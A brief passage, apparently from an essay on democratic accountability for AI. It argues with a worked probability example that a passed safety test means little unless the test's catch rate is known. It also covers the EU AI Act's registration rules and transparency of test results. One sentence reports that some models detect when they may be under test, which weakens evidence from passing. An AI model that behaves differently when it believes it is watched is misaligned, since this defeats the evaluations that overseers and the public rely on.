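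A voter who doesn't know how often a test catches dangerous models learns almost nothing from hearing that a model passed. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and that safe models always pass. If the test catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones, a model that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. If the test catches none of them, the chance is still 10 percent. A voter who knows nothing about the test can't tell which figure applies. Some models also now show signs of detecting that they may be in a test, so even a pass on a well-understood test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

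The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, provides for a public database of high-risk systems, but companies register systems for critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, with national authorities instead. People might therefore be able to look up software used to screen job applications but not software used to decide when to cut power to homes.

The "demonstrably and verifiably" clause of the tracking condition would require more than this, because someone must be able to show that a system responds to the public's reasons. Weber thought officials kept parliaments weak by hiding what they knew. A legislature can usually pass a law making the test results public, even if it cannot make a grid plan easier to understand.
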